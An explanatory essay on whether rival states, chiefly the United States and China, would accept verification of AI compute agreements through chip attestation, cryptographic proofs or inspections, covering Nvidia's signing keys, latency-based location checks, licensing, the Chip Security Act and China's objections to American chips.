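# Would rival states accept AI verification based on cryptography, hardware or inspections?

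## What rival states would be asked to accept

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Arms control treaties have relied on satellites, data exchanges and visiting inspectors. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would need comparable methods, mostly to check data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips that companies and governments use to develop and run AI models. Each state would have to let a rival, or an international body in which the rival has a say, learn something about what its chips do.

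No treaty limits AI development in this way, and diplomacy is at an early stage. After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry described talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* think the two governments might set up a way to notify each other of such incidents, but do not expect talks on comprehensive governance. Researchers have nonetheless worked out in some detail what a treaty with checks would involve.

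### A cap on training runs

Most of the proposed limits are on computing power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers limits on the capacity of data centres and on the size of a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. A run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, which was roughly 10<sup>25</sup> for the largest runs of 2024. An agreement could also restrict how AI is used. The possible rules in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) include a halt to large-scale deployment of any model that poses unmanageable risks, and restrictions on models specialised for military purposes.

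Computing power attracts this attention because chips are physical objects that can be counted. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that data and algorithms are far harder to control, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the number of operations anyone may use to train a model, and that other states join. One data centre under the cap is in the United States and uses American chips. Another is in China and uses both American and Chinese chips. A third belongs to a state allied with neither power, which bought American chips and rents out computing time to foreign customers. Each of these states is a host, meaning a state whose data centres are checked. The inspecting party is the state or international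 body that does the checking, and Washington and Beijing would each want to inspect too.

A government that kept to the cap while its rival secretly broke it would end up with the weaker models, so neither government has much reason to sign unless it expects to notice a breach. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can last only if each player can detect the other's defection. Verification also lets a compliant state show that it is complying.

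States can do some verification from outside, with their own satellites and intelligence services. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. Even a perfect photograph of a data centre would not show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, because the same hardware does both. The inspecting party needs the host's cooperation to find that out.

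The inspecting party needs to establish that the declared runs took place as described and stayed under the cap, that the declared chips did no other large job, and that no large stock of undeclared chips exists. Part of this is accounting for chip-hours. Ten thousand chips have 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the host can account for 7.1 million of them, the inspecting party has to judge whether the remaining 100,000 would suffice for a breach when added to similar gaps at other sites. Gaps at other sites matter because engineers can spread one training run over several data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run.

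### Three families of method

One family of methods relies on security built into the chips. Some AI chips can already block startup if the system software is unapproved, and some can run an agreed program on data that several parties keep secret from one another. A chip that holds a secret key can also sign a statement about its identity, software or state, which others can check (an attestation). Under the cap, every chip in the three data centres would sign a record of its share of each run, and the inspecting party would add up the records. The same hardware could also enforce the cap if the chips stopped or slowed down whenever a periodic licence failed to arrive. Baker and colleagues consider on-chip security the most transparent way to learn what a chip did, but say it has severe, unsolved security problems. Hardware flaws usually last for the life of the chip, and Baker and colleagues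 estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds the approach feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice", and adds that the political opportunity will last only while so few firms make the chips.

With cryptographic proofs, the inspecting party checks a mathematical relation without seeing the host's data. The host first hands over a commitment, a short string that fixes its training code, data and results without revealing them, so that it cannot later substitute others unnoticed. A computer that both sides trust can then re-run randomly chosen segments of the training on the committed data and report whether the results match. Harack and colleagues would run such tests in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Alternatively, the host can compute a zero-knowledge proof,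 which shows that a statement is true (here, that the run used fewer operations than the cap allows) and reveals nothing else. Both methods check only the run that the host declared, so neither would detect a run on undeclared chips.

On-site inspection is the oldest of the three. Inspectors enter the data centre, count the chips, check how they are cabled together and install cameras or seals so that nothing leaves between visits. Agreed limits let the host shield anything unrelated to the treaty. Scher and Thiergart think that such visits could begin at once and could often substitute for technology that is not ready. Harack and colleagues are not very worried about what a visitor would learn, since a person walking past server racks sees the layout, inventory and wiring, which the visit is meant to check. They worry more about scale, because nobody can inspect millions of chips in detail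 and at short intervals. They would therefore use inspectors for the initial check, random visits and challenge inspections, which the inspecting party demands at a site of its choosing.

Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include verification by the chips themselves, and four include a cryptographic proof of training.

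### Two fears

The inspecting party fears deception. A host might tamper with a chip so that it signs false records, or show inspectors a compliant building while a forbidden run proceeds in another. Harack and colleagues explain that it is harder for a state to prove that it lacks something than to prove that it has it. A state can demonstrate a capability by using it, but to show that it has no hidden data centre it must let others look in a great many places, and some doubt still remains.

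The host fears that the checks could be used for spying. A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. The algorithms behind it are nearly as sensitive. The host also fears being targeted, because a list of where it keeps its AI chips could help an attacker. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist giving such a list. Baker and colleagues are less worried, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Finally, the host fears that its rival will switch the chips off during a trade dispute or on the eve of a war. This fear applies most to methods that enforce the cap as well as check it.

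A device that one side supplies can satisfy only one of these fears. Take a box that sits on the network cables of a data centre, samples the traffic between chips and reports whether it fits the declared work. If the inspecting party built the box, the host has to wonder what else it records and whether it can disrupt the machines. If the host built it, the inspecting party has to wonder whether it reports "compliant" whatever happens. A chip raises the same difficulty, and moving it from one country to another changes who has the complaint:

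| Data centre | With an American-built device | With a Chinese-built device |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States, China inspecting | China fears deception | The United States fears spying and sabotage |
| In China, the United States inspecting | China fears spying and sabotage | The United States fears deception |
| In a third state, both inspecting | The third state fears spying and a cut-off; China fears deception | The third state fears spying and a cut-off; the United States fears deception |

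The third state has no device of its own to propose, and whichever device it accepts will leave both itself and one of the great powers unsatisfied. The supplier cannot fully trust its own device either, because the device sits in the host's building, where the host's engineers have all the time they need to open it. This is why Baker and colleagues count a chip's surroundings among the things an inspecting party cannot trust.

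### Acceptability

A method is technically sound if it would catch a breach with high probability, provided its parts work as specified. It is acceptable to a state if the government would agree to live under it while assuming that its rival will exploit whatever it can. A method can have one property without the other. For example, a flawless licence lock on every chip in China would be sound, but Beijing would have good reason to refuse it if Washington issued the licences. States could easily accept inspections limited to sites they chose themselves, though such inspections would catch very few breaches.

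Whether a distrustful government would accept a method depends partly on who built the equipment and who can examine it. A good enough examination can make up for a suspect builder, but this is not possible at present with the most advanced chips. According to Harack and colleagues, the known ways of checking the full structure of a finished chip would destroy it. Simpler devices, which older factories can make, give the parties a better chance to inspect a design together or even manufacture it jointly.

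What the method leaks also matters. A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" reveals much less than an inspector taking notes, and a method that revealed nothing beyond compliance would remove the conflict between transparency and security. Harack and colleagues add that a leak matters less if the rival's intelligence services already know the secret.

A verification method may not bind both sides equally. A lock that a manufacturer puts only into exported chips constrains the importing state but not the exporting one. Even a cap with identical wording for both states affects the leader and the follower differently. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and suggests that each state's gains from signing may be sensitive to the size of that gap.

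The last test is who can withdraw, and how much that would harm the others. If the chips in the third state need a fresh licence every month and an American office issues it, Washington can leave the agreement and shut down the data centre by withholding the licences. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which the host's own chips issue the licences and the inspecting party can watch the process but not block it. Harack and colleagues note that where the parties put the neutral data centre or the licensing system affects how each imagines the other withdrawing.

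### How the main surveys treat politics

Much of the discussion draws on three long reports, which treat political feasibility differently. Harack and colleagues include it in their findings. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify by then, for political as much as technical reasons. They doubt that states would accept new mechanisms inside chips, and they prefer separate devices that both sides have examined. They also set out seven political choices that negotiators would face, including how much certainty to demand, how long to delay each check and whether human judgment is needed at all. They acknowledge that all of this depends on political will.

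Baker and colleagues focus mainly on redundancy. They describe six layers of verification, each meant to detect violations by itself: security features in chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat political objections as engineering requirements, chiefly that a device must keep the host's secrets and contain no hidden functions. They leave open which organisation would do the checking, though a suspicious government would care strongly about this. They expect that determined states could circumvent the hardware-based layers until much more research is done.

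Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will on both sides and ask how the United States and China could verify a bilateral agreement. One of their worked cases is a limit on large training runs. Most of the methods they describe still need years of research. Assuming political will is reasonable in a study of what is technically possible, but it means their cautious optimism is little evidence of whether either government would sign. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and exclude "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions" from their analysis.

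*The Closing Window* (2026) holds that the great powers need at least enough trust to agree on a verification regime, and proposes that they build it by exchanging information, such as the locations of their major data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts more weight on fear as a reason to accept verification. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, despite the loss of sovereignty, because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war. A similar conviction about AI might lead states to accept verification. The precedent fits the third state in the example better than it fits the United States or China, since the treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections.

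## What a security module inside a chip gives to its maker

A signed report from a chip is only as trustworthy as the keys it relies on, and the company that designed the chip controls most of those keys. For AI chips, that company is usually Nvidia, an American firm subject to American law. The part of a chip that holds its secret keys and fixed code is called the root of trust, because every other claim about the chip's security depends on it.

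### From a key to a believable report

The keys come in pairs. Whoever has the private key can sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

Each chip receives its own private key at the factory. In some designs, the factory's equipment generates the key and writes it into the chip. The maker could then keep a copy and use it to sign a report that appears to come from a particular chip in, say, Malaysia. In other designs, the chip generates the key itself, and the key never leaves the chip. A foreign buyer cannot easily confirm which design it has bought, because a full examination would destroy the chip.

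The chip also needs firmware, the low-level software that runs it. The maker signs each version with a second private key, which it keeps on its own premises, and the chip stores the matching public key, usually in memory that nobody can rewrite. Anyone who controls the signing key can sign an update that every chip of that model will accept, including one that slows the chip or changes what it reports. The operator still has to install the update, and a data centre with no outside connection can choose not to, but it then misses security fixes too.

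Secure boot relies on the same signing key. When the chip starts, its fixed code checks the signature on the firmware and halts if the check fails. This stops both hackers and the chip's owner from running altered firmware. A Chinese operator that distrusted Nvidia's firmware could not run a replacement, even if its engineers knew what to remove.

For an attestation, the chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware and settings and signs it with its own private key. The signed message normally includes a fresh random number from whoever is asking, so nobody can replay an old answer. The signed message alone proves little, because anyone can generate a key pair and claim it belongs to an H100.

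The maker's certificate closes that gap. It is a statement, signed with the maker's most closely guarded key, that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. Whoever controls the maker's key can certify a chip that does not exist. This should worry China most when it inspects a data centre in the United States, because an ordinary computer with a certified key could report an innocent workload every month while the real chips did something else. The maker can also withdraw a genuine chip's certificate, after which nobody has reason to believe the chip's reports.

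Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres, shows how much of the verification process one company can run. According to Nvidia, the chip signs its measurements with certificates that lead back to Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia's attestation service then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A cloud company has little reason to object, since it already trusts its supplier, but a Chinese ministry that accepted a pass as evidence about an American data centre would depend on Nvidia at every step.

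None of this shows that Nvidia has misused a key. On 31 July 2025 China's cyber regulator raised "serious security issues" with the company over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chip (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published a few days later, denies that its chips contain these hidden functions. But ordinary signing keys confer the powers described above even if nothing is hidden in the chip. A Chinese firm that exported AI chips would have the same powers over its customers.

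### Location from delay

One use of attestation is to estimate where a chip is. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the exchange to estimate how far away the chip is. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts country-level location checks among the few mechanisms that the United States could implement immediately.

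Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away:

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2

The chip's computation, the switches on the route and the bends in the cable add delay, so the real distance is usually well below this limit.

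If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply puts the chip inside a circle that covers peninsular Malaysia and most of Sumatra but no part of mainland China. A 30-millisecond reply widens the radius to 3,000 km, which includes Hong Kong and Guangzhou. The chip might be in either city, or a few streets from the server on a slow connection. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a server there could not rule out China. The method works well only if the server is close to the chip and both are far from the border that matters.

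An operator can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. The upper limit on the chip's distance is therefore fairly robust, though it depends on the medium. A radio or laser link through air carries signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an inspecting party worried about such a link would have to treat a 10-millisecond round trip as allowing a distance of up to 1,500 km.

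A more serious weakness is that the timing shows the location of whatever holds the key, which may not be the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a small computer next to the server and take the chip anywhere. A host state has the resources and physical access to attempt this, and CNAS acknowledges that commercial security features are not typically designed to withstand such an attacker.

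The delay also does not show what the chip is computing or for whom. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. A chip that does not respond could be in China, or it could just be broken or switched off.

Location checks are more useful for catching chips that disappear between visits. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. A daily signal would have quickly shown that they were missing. Under the training cap from the previous section, such signals would help the parties keep track of declared chips but would not count the operations they perform.

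Two rival inspecting parties would each want their own servers, since whoever runs a server could falsely claim that a reply came late. The host would want some say in where the servers are placed. A reply in 1 millisecond shows that the chip is within 100 km of the server, and several servers around one site would narrow its position further, which would again raise the fear that an inspecting party is collecting targets.

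### Licences

With offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence. In the version CNAS describes, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations, and slows down or turns off when the licence runs out. The licence is a short signed message that an operator could load from a memory stick, so the chip needs no permanent connection to the licensing office.

This could enforce a cap quite directly. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or roughly 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> in a 30-day month. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of peak speed would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a month. If the licensing office allowed each chip only 10<sup>20</sup> operations a month, together they could perform at most 10<sup>24</sup>. However, the meter would count all operations alike, so the allowance would also restrict a host that only wanted to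 answer customers' questions.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that being able to enforce licences would build confidence in mutual compliance and so give states more reason to cooperate. That is plausible for the state that issues the licences, but the state that depends on them has much more to lose than it would from reporting alone.

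If an operator blocks a chip's reports, the inspecting party loses information but the computation continues. Disconnecting the data centre from the internet therefore protects against unwanted reporting, but it doesn't help when a licence expires and the computation stops. The issuer can cause this by withholding licences, without breaking into anything, and can blame a technical fault.

Licensing also gives the maker more control over firmware. CNAS says one advantage of licences is that they could force users to keep their chips updated, which would allow security flaws to be fixed remotely. But a rival state could then no longer refuse an update it distrusted.

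A longer licence makes the threat of a cut-off less serious, because a host licensed for a year has that long to find other chips after a political break. It also gives a host that intends to cheat a year to do so. Daily licences would stop cheating almost at once, but an honest host could lose the use of its chips from one day to the next. The parties could perhaps base the licence length on how long a forbidden training run would take, although this gets shorter as chips improve.

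### What Washington is requiring

American legislation has so far focused on location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from moving American AI chips to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the bill does not specify how manufacturers should track their chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 does not specify this either. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and includes periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after enactment to require it. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean "unannounced", so a smuggler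 could prepare for the audits.

The act could therefore take effect without any change to a chip. Infobae reports that it would reveal where diverted processors are but would not let Washington disable them.

The bill's prospects improved sharply in late 2026. The Senate had already put it into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Beijing has repeatedly denounced this and two related bills as attempts to weaponise trade and technology, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense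 bill* reports.

For some time the industry's main objection was that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". MIT Technology Review reported on 12 November that Nvidia had privately taken a different view. According to a summary of the report in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the account. Foster wants the act to pass, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, and within three weeks Nvidia was publicly offering a tool for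 the purpose.

That tool is Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use it, so that they can verify the identity and location of their products when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. Nvidia says the tool currently covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip most used for AI), but does not break the number down by country. That is far fewer than the 4 million H100s in Baker and colleagues' estimate of replacement costs. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

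Nvidia has not given a start date or said exactly how audits will check location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An earlier Reuters report, summarised by The Decoder, described inferring location from network delay. Nvidia also has not disclosed a penalty for refusing, and it may not need one if customers expect the tool to ease their access to chips. A sales executive at an Nvidia reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026) that his company would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approved.

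Foster also plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. If Congress passed the bill, American law would go beyond tracking and reporting to the kind of control that a rival has most reason to fear.

### Software the operator runs, and functions in the chip

Fleet Intelligence is mainly a program that operators install on their own servers, not a tracking circuit. The program is open source, so outsiders can examine its code, and read-only, so it collects data without changing the machine's configuration. Unlike a function fixed in the silicon, it can also be deleted by the operator, though doing so might affect the operator's relations with Nvidia.

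In an August 2025 post, Nvidia contrasted optional software under the user's control with a hardwired kill switch, which it compared to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. When Nvidia first previewed its Fleet Intelligence software, customers could choose whether to use it, Converge Digest reported. It is now set to become compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The tool is still software, but the requirement removes much of the user control that Nvidia's contrast depended on.

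Open code also gives only limited reassurance. By reading it, an auditor can establish what the program collects and sends, but cannot examine the chip that produces the signed evidence or the Nvidia servers that issue the verdict. Fleet Intelligence does not support attestation on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

Firmware lies between the two. O'Gara and colleagues note that some of the proposed mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers, because they can build on features that chips already have, such as secure boot. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, also says a software update would suffice and would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. This is a good argument about cost and ordinary security, but it could worry a distrustful foreign owner. If an update can add location reporting to a chip years after its sale, the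 owner can learn little from inspecting the chip today about what it will do after the next update.

### Can an export-control device serve a treaty?

The Chip Security Act supports the view that a mechanism built to enforce one state's export controls can never be a neutral treaty instrument. It would apply to chips sent abroad but not to those in American data centres. Its purpose is to show Washington whether chips have reached "destinations of concern", China above all, so Beijing would gain nothing from its success. Some of the research has a similar slant. O’Gara and colleagues hope that these mechanisms will support international agreements, but they also want access to large-scale computing to follow rules "agreed by democratic nations".

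China might still accept such a mechanism in exchange for chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments would have less need to keep chips from adversaries if they were confident they could monitor how the chips were used, though they concede that this confidence might have to be extremely high before any state relaxed its controls. Congress is currently moving toward tighter controls, and one of the measures accompanying the Chip Security Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months.

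A circuit that checks a signature works the same way whoever owns the key. Engineers could build it to require signatures from several states, so that no government could issue certificates, updates or licences alone.

How much joint signatures help depends on what is being signed. If a chip's certificate needed both an American and a Chinese signature, neither side could certify a nonexistent chip without the other's help, and a refusal to sign would only leave the chip unverified. Joint signatures on firmware would stop either side from secretly issuing a hostile update, but they would also let either side delay an urgent fix.

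Licensing is harder to control jointly than reporting. If *n* parties hold keys and *t* of them must sign, any *t* parties can issue a licence and any *n* − *t* + 1 can block one. With two keyholders and two required signatures, each can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Beijing could stop a computing cluster in Texas this way, which Washington would hardly accept. If one signature is enough, each state can license itself and ignore the cap. With three keyholders and two required signatures, neither great power can issue or block a licence alone, but each has to worry that the third will side with its rival. Joint keys would thus make reporting considerably more acceptable, but for licensing they mostly shift the dispute to who holds the third key.

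Joint signatures would also leave the maker in control of the silicon. A designer could keep copies of the chips' private keys or add a backdoor that bypasses the joint signatures, and a state would need some part in designing or examining the hardware to rule this out. Chips already in use have fixed code that accepts the maker's firmware key, and nobody can replace that code. Nvidia could sign an update that transferred licensing on those chips to a joint body, but it could later sign another that reversed the transfer.

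## China's objections to American chips

Putting a chip's keys under joint control would not help if China refused to buy the chip. Beijing has already objected on security grounds to the American H20 chip, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers after Washington restricted its better chips in 2023. The United States banned sales of the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* notes that Nvidia then reportedly ordered 300,000 more from its manufacturer. On 31 July, China's cyber regulator summoned the company.

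### The summons of July 2025

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives an English version of the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) statement, which is a few sentences long. The CAC claimed, without explanation, that Nvidia's chips have serious security problems. It then cited two pieces of evidence: American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking features, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". The CAC therefore required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting materials.

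The point about lawmakers was accurate. Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. A week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The word "existing" is unlikely to have reassured Beijing. Five days after the summons, a senior American official confirmed discussions about possible "software or physical changes" to chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

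The CAC's point about experts is weaker, because it did not name them and a technology can be mature without being in the H20. The statement also does not describe any flaw found in the chip. In effect, the CAC asked Nvidia to prove that the chip had no flaw, which is hard for any supplier to do.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The CAC invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. According to Geopolitechs, one of the relevant articles allows officials to summon the head of a network operator when they discover a significant security risk, and the others give them similar powers over organisations that process data. These provisions fit a cloud company better than a chip supplier whose customers run the networks. The fines that Geopolitechs considers likely are at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is trivial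 for Nvidia. The CAC had not opened a formal cybersecurity review, which would have been much more serious because it would have allowed the government to stop state bodies from buying the chip.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and provide no "means for remote access or control by anyone". It repeated the denial to China Daily the next day (Ma, 2025, *Nvidia responds to security summoning*). Even if the denial is true, Nvidia still controls the firmware updates.

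### From the H20 to the H200

No known public finding against the H20 followed, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from using it. By 12 August they had sent notices to a range of firms, according to Bloomberg's sources in *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest against using the chip for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

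In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and that a third party in the United States had to test the chips for performance and security before they left. A buyer worried about tampering might well dislike the testing requirement because it creates an opportunity to tamper, although the requirement is not evidence that anyone did.

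The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 Nvidia H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. When a reporter asked about the chips in Hong Kong on 9 November 2026, the foreign ministry's spokesman said that China's position on American chips was consistent and referred the question to the responsible authorities, as 孟 reported in *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应* (2026). Nvidia told the American securities regulator in August that the Chinese government had restricted the sales, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

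On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but gave no reason. It was facing criticism in Washington over its dealings with China, and an analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought the decision was an attempt to reassure regulators. The US still bans exports to China of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips. Both governments have helped close the market, so Nvidia's lost sales are a poor measure of how much Beijing distrusts its chips.

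### An older policy

China was replacing foreign roots of trust long before the H20. Rules dating from 1999 restricted the import and sale of foreign encryption products. Many computers contain a root of trust called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that stores keys and records which software the machine started. A consortium founded by American firms sets the TPM standard. In 2007 China's cipher regulator published a specification for a domestic equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which does much the same job with Chinese ciphers. The later TPM 2.0 standard also allows Chinese ciphers, so the two approaches have partly converged. Beijing evidently did not object to using a chip to attest to a machine's software, provided that the ciphers and manufacturers were Chinese.

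Chinese policy has long used the phrase "secure and controllable" for technology the state is willing to depend on. In 2014 the banking regulator set a target for such products to make up 75% of banks' information technology by 2019. It also drafted rules requiring suppliers to disclose source code, but suspended them in 2015 after foreign governments and companies objected. Under the cybersecurity review rules of 2020, officials also consider whether political, diplomatic or trade disputes could interrupt supply. By that standard, American export controls make an American chip a security risk even if its circuits are sound.

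Micron, which makes memory chips, was the first American company to go through a full review. The CAC opened it on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed, without publishing technical details. The ruling applied to operators of critical information infrastructure, which Geopolitechs describes as mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises. Other Chinese companies became cautious too, and in October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China.

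In November 2025 Reuters reported Chinese guidance requiring new data centres that receive any state money to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The guidance went much further than the Micron ruling because it covered every foreign supplier and required no finding against any of them.

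The United States has reasoned similarly about Chinese equipment. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, although it published no proof of a backdoor.

### Security, industrial policy or bargaining

There is decent evidence that the security fear is real. On 21 July 2025, ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that manufacturers might deliberately build backdoors into foreign chips and use remote signals to control the devices. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips. The August notices were also strictest about government and security work, as one would expect if officials feared spying or sabotage. The Trusted Cryptography Module is more ambiguous evidence, because it also created a market for Chinese security chips.

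Support for domestic chipmakers explains the breadth of China's restrictions better than security concerns do. The data-centre guidance excluded all foreign AI chips regardless of their security features, and Financial Express links the H200 import limits to Beijing's efforts to make technology companies use domestic processors. American officials may have strengthened the case for this policy. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 increased after the US treasury and commerce secretaries said the chip was not advanced and that selling it could curb Huawei's growth in China.

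The timing of the summons suggests that Beijing was bargaining. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, points out that it came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington approved the H20. A summons let Beijing threaten a review without starting one, and the Micron case had already shown that a review could bring senior American politicians into negotiations. However, if Beijing mainly wanted better chips, it should have welcomed the H200, and most of those chips ended up waiting in Hong Kong. Perhaps it was holding out for Blackwell chips, or for the machines to make its own, but that version of the theory is harder to test.

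A technical offer could help distinguish security fears from the other motives. Suppose Nvidia let Chinese buyers install their own firmware keys and let a Chinese laboratory take apart as many sample chips as it wanted. If Beijing were mainly worried about backdoors, it would ask detailed questions about the design and might then relax its restrictions, at least for ordinary commercial use. If it were protecting Huawei, it would keep the restrictions until Huawei could meet demand, and probably afterwards. If it were bargaining, it would relax them after a concession from Washington, even if the chip had not changed. Test results from the CAC, or the documents it demanded from Nvidia, would also help distinguish these motives.

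On the evidence so far, industrial policy is probably the best explanation for China's limits on the H200, while security concerns better explain why it is especially hostile to American chips in government work. A treaty that provided for shared keys and joint examination could reduce fear of backdoors, but it would not make Beijing buy a competitor's product. However, a government that refuses American chips to help Huawei may not object to inspectors verifying what Huawei's chips are doing.

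### Does the tracking requirement support the complaint?

The CAC's claim that the tracking technology was mature looks reasonable now that Nvidia has decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. There is still no comparable evidence for remote shutdown. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, cautions against thinking of Fleet Intelligence as a built-in GPS locator or a remote shutdown system.

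The requirement does not show that the H20 contained a backdoor either. Fleet Intelligence is separate software that cannot attest Hopper chips such as the H20.

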